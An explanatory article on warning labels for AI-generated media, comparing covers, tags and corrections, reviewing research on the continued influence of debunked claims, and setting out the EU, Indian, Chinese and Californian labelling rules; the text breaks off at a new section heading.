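# Labels Before, Beside and After AI-Generated Media: What Each Does to Belief in a Fake

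## Covers, tags, corrections and the persistence of false beliefs

A content label is a short notice that a platform, or the person posting, attaches to an image, a recording or a video. Generative AI has made realistic pictures and voices easy to produce, and labels have become a favoured response because they add a warning while leaving the item in circulation. Researchers call this soft moderation, to distinguish it from deletion. Whether a label works depends largely on when the viewer reads it and what it is meant to change in the viewer's mind.

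Platforms were labeling misinformation before the current wave of AI media. In 2016 Facebook began marking stories that fact-checkers had debunked as "disputed", and about a year later it began placing fact-checks under misleading stories, as Sharevski, Alsaadi and colleagues recount in *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021). Twitter, now called X, started later and tried two designs at once.

### Twitter's two warnings and the three timings

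Twitter began putting warnings on doctored and false images in March 2020, according to DW's *How does Twitter's tweet labeling work?* (2020), and extended them to claims about COVID-19 in May. Twitter's announcement, *Updating our approach to misleading information*, described the milder measure as a label on the tweet that linked to a page of further information. If a tweet had more potential for harm, people would see a warning "before they view it". Michigan Public (2020) reported that this warning would cover the tweet, and that users could then open a page of discussion by outside experts or view the tweet anyway.

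A tag is a notice under a visible post. A cover, which researchers also call an interstitial warning, is a screen that hides a post until the viewer clicks through. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy in November 2022, but the tag has since returned for a new purpose. In January 2026 X announced a "Manipulated Media" notice. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) could describe only one example, in which the notice appeared at the bottom of a video.

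Sharevski and colleagues tested covers and tags on a misleading tweet about COVID-19 vaccines and found that only the covers lowered its perceived accuracy.

That result comes from comparing a cover, which people see before the post, with a tag, which is a label during exposure. The tag sits below the post, and many people will reach it last, but both are on the screen together and people can look at either first. A notice after exposure is a correction, a message telling someone who has already seen the item that it was false or fabricated. An experiment that compares covers with tags therefore tests only two of the three timings. It also changes more than the timing, because a cover blocks the view and requires a click, while a platform could show a plain line of text before a video without hiding anything.

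The same label can appear with a post for one person and after it for another. Twitter applied its COVID-19 labels to tweets sent before the policy began. Someone who first saw an old tweet the day after it was labeled saw the label with it, while someone who had read the tweet a week earlier and never returned saw no label. Twitter also warned that labels might not appear on embedded tweets or for people who had not logged in.

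### AI labels and truth warnings

An AI label marks content as made or altered with AI, while a truth warning marks content as false, disputed or misleading. People easily confuse the two because the fakes that worry them most would qualify for both.

A "Made with AI" label is accurate and sufficient on a generated picture of a mountain lake posted as wallpaper, because the picture makes no claim that could mislead anyone. The label is also accurate on a fabricated video of a local official confessing to taking a bribe, but viewers must still work out for themselves that the official never said those words and that the video is therefore no evidence of a bribe. A truth warning would state outright that the confession never took place.

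Even a truth warning of that kind does not clear the official, who may have taken a bribe on some other occasion. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, used a video much like this one in their first two experiments. (A deepfake is an AI-made video in which a person appears to say or do something they never said or did.) Viewers rated whether the man was guilty on a scale whose midpoint was labelled "impossible to say". Someone who discounts the fake completely and knows nothing else about him should choose the midpoint, not "definitely not".

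A video can also need one kind of notice and not the other. Genuine footage of a riot, posted with the wrong city and year, needs a truth warning but no AI label. A video of an AI-generated presenter giving sound medical advice needs an AI label, but a truth warning on it would be false.

X now has a "Made with AI" notice that users can set when they post, as Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) reported in March. That notice is clearly an AI label, but X's "Manipulated Media" tag is harder to classify. It doesn't tell viewers whether someone generated, spliced or merely retouched the picture, and "manipulated" hints at deceit without naming a false claim. The tags and covers of 2020 were truth warnings, so anyone applying the evidence about them to AI labels has to allow for the difference in message.

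### The warehouse fire

Even when a notice convinces viewers that an item is false, the item may still influence them. The continued influence effect is the tendency of information to keep shaping people's reasoning after they learn that it is false. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named the effect in 1994, with an experiment that later researchers have reused many times.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, describe the procedure. American psychology students read a booklet of short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire, at their own pace, as they would read a newspaper. The messages suggested that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet might have started the fire. One group then read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials (cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders) in the closet, and later read a correction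 that the closet had been empty. A control group learned straight away that the closet was empty and never read about the paint.

Both groups then answered open questions about what they remembered and what they inferred. They remembered the text about equally well, but the students who had read about the paint drew on it more often in their explanations, a large difference of about one and a half standard deviations. For example, they might argue that the fire was especially intense because of the volatile materials, or that an insurer could refuse the claim because of negligence (Ecker, 2010).

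*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), an earlier conference paper, provides evidence against forgetting as the reason false beliefs persist after a correction. In the study, 81 undergraduates read versions of the same story. Of those who read the plain correction, 95% could recall it afterwards, but they still made an average of 4.14 inferences that fitted the paint and gas, compared with 4.32 among students who never received a correction. A third group read the correction together with a new explanation, gasoline-soaked rags that pointed to arson. They averaged 2.60 such inferences, not far above the 2.10 of students who had read only about the arson. However, they still mentioned the paint and gas directly about three times each, while students who had never read about them hardly did so at all.

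Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and found the effect again, but smaller. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read about the paint and then the correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted the paint. The control group gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even spread would produce. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, less than half the original, and with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to 1.3.

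The argument depends on comparison with a control group. A raw count of people who blame the closet proves little, because people who have never heard of the paint sometimes blame the closet too. Connor Desai and Reimers found no difference between their groups in 2019, but their control group had also read about the paint, in a message stating that the closet reportedly containing it had been empty. For labelled fakes, the equivalent measure is residual influence, the gap in judgement between people who saw the labelled fake and people who never saw it. A study that compares only viewers of labelled and unlabelled fakes can show that a label helps, but not how much influence remains.

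Experiments that use a story about a fire are a limited guide to social media. The review chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) points out that in many of these studies the false report and its correction come from the same source, and the events are fictional and unrelated to readers' loyalties. Johnson and Seifert's readers also had several messages in which to build an account of the fire before the correction arrived. Someone who meets a cover sees the warning first, which might make them less likely to build an account around the fake. But *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) notes that misinformation generally continues to influence people after a correction, however short the interval between the two, though the effect may be stronger after a delay.

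### Belief echoes

The warehouse questions concern causes, but a fake video of a politician may instead affect how much people like or trust that politician. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) ran three experiments and found that negative political information kept shaping attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it. This lasting effect of a claim people no longer believe is called a belief echo. It appeared even with immediate correction, which Thorson calls the "gold standard" of journalistic fact-checking.

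Thorson describes two ways a belief echo can arise. In the automatic kind, the accusation leaves a bad feeling that the correction does not fully offset. In the deliberate kind, a voter might learn that a fraud charge against a candidate is false but reason that nobody would have made it against an honest person. In the dissertation behind the article, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2014), the automatic kind appeared across party lines, while the deliberate kind was more likely when the false claim fit what the person already thought.

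Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in a larger test, *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. In two online experiments, each with more than 400 Americans, participants saw mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Some candidates faced an accusation of misconduct that a second post refuted, and others faced none. Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those never accused, by about half a standard deviation immediately and about a quarter after 20 to 30 minutes. In the second experiment, the gap was still about a quarter two days later. It persisted when the researchers counted only the cases in which participants correctly remembered which posts they had seen.

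Belief echoes are not universal. Cohen and colleagues cite two sets of studies about people outside politics in which a retraction fully undid the damage. In one set, some participants overcorrected. It is unclear why politicians would fare worse. A fake may therefore leave an echo for some victims but not others.

### Four things a label can change

A label can succeed or fail in at least four ways, and studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

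| Outcome | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Recognising the item as AI-made | Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale |
| Believing its claim | They asked separately whether the man was guilty of a crime |
| Judging the person shown | Cohen and colleagues had people rate candidates and choose between pairs of them |
| Sharing | Platforms count reposts; researchers ask people how likely they are to share |

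Clark and Lewandowsky complain that some earlier work on deepfake warnings did not measure influence at all, or asked only how "credible" the video was. A viewer could take "credible" to mean that the footage looks genuine or that the message is true, and these are separate questions for an AI label.

Sharing is the least reliable indicator of belief. Sharevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which "disputed" and "rated false" tags lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines but did not change people's stated willingness to share them. Twitter reported 29% fewer quote tweets of posts with its labels, but the researcher Savvas Zannettou found that tweets with warnings drew more engagement than other tweets from the same users. Some of that engagement came from people mocking or debunking the post, so a rise in sharing does not necessarily mean that anyone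 believed it.

An invented case illustrates how the outcomes can diverge. A video shows Ines Holt, a candidate for mayor, laughing at a tenant who has asked for help with a broken boiler. The scene never happened, and a tag under the video reads "Made with AI". A viewer notices and understands the tag. When asked, he says that the video is AI-made and that Holt did not laugh at the tenant. Yet the next day he rates her at 45 on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, while similar voters who never saw the video rate her at 55 on average. The image of her sneering may still influence his opinion, or he may suspect that people only fake such things about politicians who are a bit like that. He has also sent the clip to a friend, with a note saying that it is fake.

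A researcher who asked only about recognition would record a complete success for the tag. Holt, who is ten points down, would disagree.

In the 2021 experiment, covers outperformed tags as truth warnings on a tweet about vaccines. Anyone choosing a label needs to know whether that advantage carries over to the AI labels that the law requires on images, audio and video, and how much a fake continues to influence people who know it is fake.

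## What labelling laws say about when a label must appear

Most laws that require AI labels set a deadline for the notice but no earliest time. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake to "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". Article 50(5) requires that information to reach people clearly and "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The European Commission's *Article 50* gives this wording as of 27 July 2026, after an amending law that changed neither paragraph.

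A cover or a tag can meet that deadline. A correction comes too late.

### First exposure in the EU

The labelling deadline applies separately to each viewer. In guidelines adopted in July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that "first exposure" means the first time each person encounters the item. If a company posts an unlabelled deepfake on Monday and labels it on Tuesday, it has missed the deadline for everyone who saw it on Monday, but met it for anyone who first sees it with the label.

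The Commission allows a notice before exposure, but it warns that a notice only at the beginning is not enough if people are likely to miss the beginning. The notice should then appear again later, where possible. A notice that people can easily overlook, such as one in the terms of use or under layers of menus, does not count. The invisible, machine-readable marks that AI companies must embed in their systems' output do not count either, because viewers cannot see them without a special tool.

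The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic but invented mayor would count, though a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

Article 50(4) puts the duty to label on the "deployer", the person or organisation using the AI system, and only when the use is professional. It does not require a label on a fake someone makes purely as a hobby. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks. One measure it lists is putting "prominent markings" on deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not they were made with AI.

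The deployers' duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave AI companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market, but it gave deployers no extension, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted. Deepfakes generated before 2 August need no label, though the Commission encourages people who hold or share them to add one. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

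### The EU's code on icons and spoken disclaimers

The Act does not specify where a label goes or how long it stays. Those details are in a voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that do not sign the Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and the Commission still expects them to compare their own measures with a code that it has judged adequate.

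The Code, which the European Commission (2026) published in June, asks for images to carry an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI". The label should sit where nothing else on the screen overlaps it, such as the top right corner, and viewers should recognise it at once without clicking anything. The EU offers a free icon, but signatories can use their own equivalent. The Code also encourages a second layer of information stating whether AI generated or modified the item.

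Under the Code, the label should be part of the picture or appear to lie on top of it. The tag that Sharevski and colleagues tested in 2021 sat below a tweet, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a badge inside the frame would be easier to notice than a line of text underneath, or easier to ignore, as viewers ignore a broadcaster's logo.

For video, the label should appear at the beginning, then at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. The Code also encourages signatories to keep it on screen throughout. People who join a video late may miss an opening notice, and a screenshot or short clip can leave it out. The label should stay long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions, but the Code doesn't specify a minimum number of seconds or the length of the intervals.

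An earlier draft of the Code treated live and recorded video differently. For real-time video, it called for a persistent icon and a disclaimer at the beginning, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes*. The final Code has a single rule for video and mentions live content only as an example of content that people start watching at different times. A signatory streaming a live deepfake can therefore show the icon at intervals.

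Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, in plain language, in English or the language of the recording. Long or live recordings should repeat the disclaimer where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. Signatories may use a distinctive sound instead of words if they also teach the public what it means. If the listener has a screen, as on a phone or in many cars, a visible label should appear there too.

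The Code therefore makes it normal to warn people before they hear a recording. A label can appear on screen with a picture, but a spoken notice usually has to come before the recording or interrupt it.

All these notices are AI labels rather than warnings that the content may be false. The Code states that the disclosure is about the content's artificial origin and is not meant to tell people whether the content is trustworthy.

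### Art and satire

Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The maker must still disclose that the work contains generated or manipulated content, but may do so in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. An altered image that places a politician in a clearly humorous scene to criticise a policy would qualify. If the audience could be unsure whether the item is satire, the ordinary rule applies. The Commission treats a deepfake that is both creative and informative as informative.

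Under the Code, the label for a satirical video online may appear next to the frame instead of inside it. That placement is much closer to the tag under a tweet. A gallery or cinema can put the notice on a ticket or leaflet, so visitors may read it before they see the work.

The deadline of first exposure still applies to these works. The Code nevertheless mentions end credits as a possible place for the disclosure, which is hard to reconcile with that deadline because a film-maker who disclosed the deepfake only there would tell the audience about it after they had watched it.

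### India's rules for platforms

India places the duty to label mainly on online services rather than on whoever made the fake. Its amended information technology rules took effect on 20 February 2026 (Gazette of India, 2026). They cover "synthetically generated information", which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes as audio or visual material that is artificially created or altered with a computer, appears real, and portrays a person or event in a way that people would probably take for the real thing. The definition does not require the use of AI, so it can include a video spliced by hand, but it excludes text.

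LawWeb (2026) reports that the rules require a "prominently prefixed audio disclosure" for audio, so the notice must come before the recording. For images and video, the wording ThePrint quoted in April 2026 required only "prominent visibility in the visual display". It did not specify when the label should appear in a video or for how long.

Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, and must verify the answer before publishing it. If that check works, the label is in place for the first viewer. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July that a platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

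In April the ministry proposed a stricter rule for visual content, under which labels would last longer but not appear any earlier. Its notice, quoted in Deccan Herald's *MeitY proposes continuous label visibility on full duration of AI-generated content*, called for a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label for as long as the content lasts. ThePrint pointed out that a disclosure in only the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough.

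The proposal is part of a larger package of draft amendments. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might bring another part of the package into force separately. It is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted the continuous label. A platform that keeps a prominent label on screen throughout would satisfy either version of the rule.

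### China and California

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a compulsory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. Images must carry a conspicuous label in a suitable place. Videos must carry one on the opening frame and another around the player, and the standard requires the video label to last at least two seconds.

The Chinese measures are looser for audio. A service may put a spoken notice at the beginning, middle or end, play tones that spell "AI" in Morse code, or show a visible notice on the interface instead. Unlike the EU and Indian rules, the measures therefore allow a notice that listeners hear only after the recording has finished.

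The companies whose services generate the content must add these labels. Platforms must check files for hidden marks and put their own notice around content they find or suspect to be synthetic.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and to offer users the option of a visible one. A user who declines that option can post a picture with no visible label. The Act doesn't specify when a visible disclosure must appear or how long it must last. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the Act's starting date to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the origin data that a file carries.

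California had tried a much stricter rule for elections. AB 2839, passed in 2024, restricted deceptive fakes of candidates and exempted parodies only if they carried a disclaimer. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. In an audio recording, it had to come at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings.

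Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, noting that a disclaimer of the required size would fill Kohls's entire screen. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This law governed political speech and its disclaimer could obscure the joke, so the ruling does not make every AI label unconstitutional. But a compulsory cover on political parody would probably face the same objection, because it would hide the whole work until the viewer clicked.

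### The rules side by side

In the EU rows below, the deadline comes from the AI Act and the detail about position comes from the voluntary Code.

| Law and medium | Required position | Timing | Who must label | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, images | On the image, clear of other elements | By first exposure | Professional user of the AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, video | On the picture | At the start, after interruptions, and at intervals where possible | Professional user of the AI system | 2 August 2026 |
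| EU, audio | Spoken in the recording, and on a screen if there is one | At the start, with reminders where appropriate | Professional user of the AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, art and satire | May be beside the work | By first exposure | Professional user of the AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| India, images and video | Prominent in the visual display | No moment or duration fixed; April 2026 proposal: throughout | Online services; users declare uploads on large platforms | 20 February 2026 |
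| India, audio | Before the recording | Before listening | Online services; users declare uploads on large platforms | 20 February 2026 |
| China, images | A suitable place on the image | While the image is visible | AI services; platforms add notices | 1 September 2025 |
| China, video | Opening frame and around the player | From the start, for at least two seconds | AI services; platforms add notices | 1 September 2025 |
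| China, audio | In the recording or on the interface | Start, middle or end | AI services; platforms add notices | 1 September 2025 |
| California SB 942, images, video and audio | In the content, if the user chooses a visible label | None fixed | Large AI providers offer the option | 2 August 2026, as set by AB 853 |
| California AB 2839, election parody | On the video or in the audio | Whole video; start and end of audio, and every two minutes if long | Whoever distributed the parody | Ruled unconstitutional in August 2025 |

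### A 40-second video of a mayor

Suppose Ines Holt, the invented candidate in the boiler video, has since become mayor. In November 2026, a consultancy working for her opponents uses an AI tool to make a 40-second video that falsely shows her announcing the sale of the town's only park. The consultancy posts the video on a very large platform, where people in the EU and India can watch it.

In the EU, the consultancy must label the video. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech. The consultancy cannot claim the exception for satire, because the announcement looks like ordinary news, not an evident joke.

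If the consultancy follows the Code, the letters "AI" appear on the picture from the first frame and return at intervals. Leaving them up for all 40 seconds would be simplest with a video this short. Someone might repost only seconds 25 to 35, where Holt names the price, and a label that had disappeared after three seconds would be missing from that clip.

In India, the platform must ask the consultancy whether the video is synthetic, check the answer and show a prominent label. A three-second label might satisfy the wording in force in April, though a regulator could reasonably disagree. Under the proposed rule, the label would have to stay on screen for the full 40 seconds.

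India may prohibit the video even with a label. According to LawWeb, platforms should prevent illegal and harmful deepfakes, and the labelling rules apply to other synthetic media. A fake announcement designed to mislead a town about its mayor could well count as an illegal or harmful deepfake.

The consultancy might also release the soundtrack alone, as a "leaked recording". In India, a spoken disclosure would have to come before Holt's cloned voice. Under the EU's Code, a spoken disclosure should also come at the beginning, with a visible label if the listener has a screen.

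If a resident had made the same video as a hobby, Article 50(4) would not require a label, but the Digital Services Act would still require the platform to deal with risks from deceptive media. The Indian platform's duties would stay the same, because they do not depend on whether the uploader is a professional.

Even full compliance with the EU rules might not help Holt much, because they require the consultancy only to show viewers an AI label. A resident who saw the label could reasonably suppose that the town hall had used AI to present a real decision.

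### Whether a cover is required, or a correction enough

None of these laws requires a click-through cover. The EU allows one, since a notice may come before first exposure, and a cover stating plainly that AI made Holt's video would inform viewers in time. For an ordinary deepfake on a public platform, however, a signatory to the Code would also have to put the icon on the video itself. With only a cover, the video would carry no label once the viewer clicked, and neither would a copy that someone downloaded and posted elsewhere.

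In narrower settings, the Code accepts an advance notice on its own. A company that uses a deepfake to train its own staff can tell them beforehand, and a gallery can tell visitors at the entrance.

A correction alone would not comply in the EU. If the consultancy published the video without a label and announced the next day that AI had made it, the announcement would miss the deadline for everyone who had already watched. India requires a spoken disclosure before audio and a label visible in the display for video, so a later message would not satisfy either rule. China allows a notice at the end of a recording, which is the closest any of these rules comes to a correction, but that notice is still part of the recording or its interface and does not identify a claim as false.

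Signatories to the EU's Code undertake to fix missing labels without undue delay once someone reports them with good evidence, which protects people who have not yet seen the item. Article 50 does not require anyone to contact the people who saw it unlabelled, but a platform or deployer can send them a correction as well as adding a label.

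## Choosing between a cover and a tag for the moment of viewing

A platform that must put an AI label on a deepfake may also put a cover in front of it. The best-known evidence for doing so is the 2021 Twitter experiment, in which only the covers lowered belief. But the researchers compared each warning only with no warning. When another team compared covers with tags directly, on an imitation of Facebook, both cut people's interactions with false posts by almost the same amount.

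### The vaccine experiment

Sharevski and colleagues surveyed 319 American Twitter users in January and February 2021, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. Three groups saw a misleading tweet, one with no warning, one with a tag below it and one with a cover in front of it. The other three groups saw an accurate tweet in the same three versions.

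The misleading tweet blamed COVID-19 vaccines for a rare adverse effect that the evidence at the time linked to the virus. The accurate tweet gave official US advice about the second dose for people who had reacted badly to the first. Both tweets appeared to come from verified accounts and to have drawn a large response, but the researchers had invented the accounts.

People who saw the misleading tweet without a warning rated it "somewhat accurate" on average, while people who saw it with the cover rated it "not very accurate". That difference was statistically significant (U = 1841, p = .004), but the difference between the tag and no warning was not (U = 1620.5, p = .217).

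The U comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which suits ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. The test pairs each person in one group with each person in the other and counts the pairs in which the person from a chosen group gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half. With about 53 people in each group there are roughly 2,800 pairs, so a warning with no effect should produce a U near 1,400. The cover's U of 1,841 means that in about two-thirds of pairs, the person who saw the bare tweet rated it more accurate than the person who saw the cover did. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the cover had no effect.

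On the accurate tweet, neither warning made a significant difference (p = .063 for the tag and .087 for the cover). Sharevski and colleagues found this reassuring because it suggested that people were judging the tweet and not the warning. But both results narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold, and with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It therefore doesn't show that a cover placed on a true post by mistake does no harm.

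### Did the cover beat the tag?

Sharevski and colleagues concluded that covers are more effective than tags because the cover had a statistically significant effect and the tag did not. That does not show a significant difference between the two warnings. In a sample this small, a tag that worked half as well as the cover could miss the significance threshold while the cover passed it.

Their p-values allow a rough estimate of a direct comparison between the cover and the tag. Assuming groups of equal size with similarly spread ratings, the cover's effect was about 2.88 times its standard error and the tag's about 1.23 times. The paper does not state whether the tag group rated the tweet slightly lower or slightly higher than the group with no warning. If the tag group's ratings were lower, the gap between cover and tag was about 1.65 standard errors (p ≈ .10), so the cover's advantage could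 be due to chance. If they were higher, the gap was about 4.1 standard errors, and the cover clearly outperformed the tag.

Even a large advantage for the cover over the tag would not show that hiding the tweet caused it, because the two also differed in other ways. The tag had an exclamation mark and the words "Get the facts about COVID-19" in Twitter's ordinary blue, wording that would also suit a public health leaflet. The cover stated that the tweet had broken Twitter's rules on "misleading and potentially harmful information". It was also bigger, appeared before the tweet and required a click. Sharevski and colleagues called the tag's message ambiguous and proposed testing a bold red one that read "This is COVID-19 misinformation". They added that a tag above the tweet might have given a different result.

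The experiment shows that one strongly worded cover lowered belief in one tweet. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the format, an experimenter could print the cover's sentence under the tweet and put "Get the facts" on a cover.

### Attitudes to vaccines are not belief echoes

Sharevski and colleagues also reported "belief echoes" that tags could not dispel. Thorson used the term for effects of a claim that persist after people stop believing it, but the 2021 study measured only associations between people's attitudes to vaccines and their ratings of the tweet.

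People who thought the vaccines unsafe tended to rate the misleading tweet as more accurate. The correlation was .61 among those who saw the tag and .33 among those who saw no warning. But someone who already distrusted vaccines would probably find a tweet about their dangers plausible before it could influence them. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they could not observe whether an attitude outlasted a belief. The three groups shown the accurate tweet might have served as a rough control because they never saw the misleading one, but the researchers did not compare vaccine attitudes between the groups.

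People's judgements of the covered tweet still varied with their prior views. Accuracy ratings in the cover group did not correlate significantly with beliefs about vaccine safety, but people who doubted that an effective vaccine was possible rated the tweet as more accurate than others did (p = .002). People who were hesitant about being vaccinated also rated it as more accurate than those who wanted the vaccine. These results concern who believes a misleading tweet and do not measure continued influence.

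### Covers in search results

The idea of a cover comes from computer security. Web browsers once warned about dangerous sites with an icon or a line of text, which people tended to ignore, so browser makers switched to full-page warnings that users had to dismiss. In a 2008 experiment by Egelman and colleagues, 79% of participants turned back at an interrupting warning and only 13% at a passive one. Social media companies were slow to follow. Princeton CITP's *Warnings That Work* (2021) described the latest Facebook and Twitter warnings as friendly in style, with small icons, and placed discreetly below the content.

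Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, tested whether interruption would also work against disinformation. They asked 40 students to look up four facts on Google and suggested two websites for each. In two of the four searches, the first website came with a warning. Half the students saw a "contextual" warning, with bold text and a red exclamation icon next to the search result. After clicking the result, the other half saw an interstitial, a full red page modelled on the Chrome browser's malware warning.

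The interstitial had much more effect on what the students did than the contextual warning. They continued to the flagged page in 18 of 40 encounters with the interstitial, compared with 33 of 40 with the contextual warning. They visited the other website in 23 of 40 encounters with the interstitial, compared with 11 of 40 with the contextual warning.

In this setting, students could read the tag (a contextual warning) before choosing a result, but saw the cover (an interstitial) only after clicking. The tag still did worse, largely because students overlooked or misunderstood it. In interviews, 13 of the 20 students in the contextual group did not know that they had seen disinformation warnings. Most of the group had noticed something, but nine had noticed only the icon, not the text.

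All 20 students in the other group noticed the interstitial, but only 12 understood that it was about disinformation. Seven thought it was about a virus or some other danger and quickly went back without reading it, so they learned nothing from it about whether the page was true.

Kaiser and colleagues then tested eight interstitial warnings on 238 online workers, using a simulated search engine. Participants looked at more than one source in 86% of searches with a warning, compared with 19% without one. Part of that increase came from the task's design, since anyone who turned back at the warning had to open another result to find the answer.

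Four of the designs explained the problem in black text on white, and the other four tried to frighten people with white text on red. The bluntest read only "WARNING: This website is dangerous." Among liberals, it scored −1.94 for informativeness about disinformation on a scale from −2 to 2, while the clearest explanatory warning scored 1.41. Yet liberals sought another source 85% of the time after the blunt warning and 87% after the clear one. Conservatives also showed no significant difference in how often they sought another source after their most and least informative warnings.

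Kaiser and colleagues suspected that friction, the inconvenience of getting past the warning, caused much of the change. They did not test friction directly or measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. Their task also made it easy to turn back, because another website had the same fact. Someone scrolling through a feed is not usually looking for a particular fact, and may be more curious about what is behind the cover.

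### The same warning as a tag and as a cover

*To Share or Not to Share*, by Gruzd, Mai and Soares, includes the comparison missing from the 2021 study. In March 2023 they recruited 1,500 Canadian Facebook users and had them spend at least ten minutes in a working imitation of a Facebook feed. The feed contained 50 posts about Ukraine. Five contained claims that fact-checkers had rated false, 35 came from credible news sources and ten were opinions.

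One group saw the false posts without warnings, another saw them with a "False Information" footnote underneath, and a third saw the picture or video blurred, with a "False Information" warning over it. Both warnings used the phrase "False Information", so differences in wording complicate this comparison less than they do the Twitter experiment.

Participants who saw no warnings interacted with the false posts 0.90 times on average, compared with 0.62 with the footnote and 0.60 with the blur. Each warning reduced interactions by about a third, and the difference between them was not significant (p = .974). The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 0.17 fewer interactions with the footnote to 0.21 fewer with the blur. There is no evidence here that the blur works better, but it could have an advantage of as much as 0.21 interactions, which would not be trivial next to the 0.28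 that the footnote prevented.

Gruzd and colleagues counted shares and reactions such as "Like" and "Love". They excluded comments and laughing reactions because most comments mocked or disputed the claims. They also excluded 302 people who had not interacted with any post, leaving 1,198. The blur was a mild cover because it hid only the picture or video, so people may have been able to read the claim without clicking.

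The bigger limitation is that the study's outcome was interaction with the posts rather than belief in the claims. After the session, the researchers asked participants how accurate the five false claims were. They treated the answers as prior beliefs and used them to predict who would interact with the posts, even though the warnings could already have changed those beliefs. Comparing the answers across the three groups would have tested directly whether a cover lowers belief more than a tag with the same verdict.

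### Manipulated political posts on X

Sharevski later tested material closer to deepfakes than vaccine tweets and search results. *Helps me Take the Post With a Grain of Salt* (Sharevski, Distler and Alt, 2025) reports two studies that showed manipulated political content to X users. The first, during the 2024 American presidential campaign, showed 925 users posts about the two candidates. The second, after the election, showed another 649 users posts about politically affiliated people and global conflicts.

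The *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) summarises the main findings of two studies that tested a label, a cover, and a label combined with a community note, which is an explanation that other users write and rate. The cover and the combination significantly lowered perceived accuracy in both studies. The summary does not list the label alone among the warnings that had an effect.

The study ranks the three warnings by friction, with the label lowest and the cover highest. Its results fit that ranking, but they also fit another explanation. Participants considered community notes more trustworthy than labels, and a note has room for reasons, so the combination may have worked because it gave people a better argument from a source they trusted more. The combination hid nothing, so a notice beside a visible post can evidently lower belief when it gives enough explanation. None of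 the eleven findings in the appendix comes from a direct comparison of the cover and the label, so the problem of 2021 remains.

The researchers describe the posts as "inauthentic" and "manipulated", words that fit both videos spliced by hand and videos made with AI. The study therefore supports warnings about manipulated political content in general, but it does not isolate the effect of telling people that something is AI-made.

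No warning changed people's willingness to share the posts in either study. Participants' written explanations suggest two reasons. Many worried that sharing inauthentic material would make them look bad on X, and a warning can do little to deter people who wouldn't have shared it anyway. Others could imagine sharing such a post out of a sense of responsibility, counting on the attached warning to stop it from misleading anyone, so a warning might make sharing feel safer to them.

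People reported these motives themselves, and the average may hide a minority who matter more. In both studies, people who often shared content on X rated the posts as more accurate and were more willing to share them. A warning that leaves the average unchanged might still affect those people, for better or worse.

The explanations also showed that participants who disliked a post's subject for political reasons tended to see the post as authentic even when it was demonstrably fake. This is a concern for Ines Holt, because the voters most ready to believe the boiler video would be those who already opposed her.

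### Tags on false headlines

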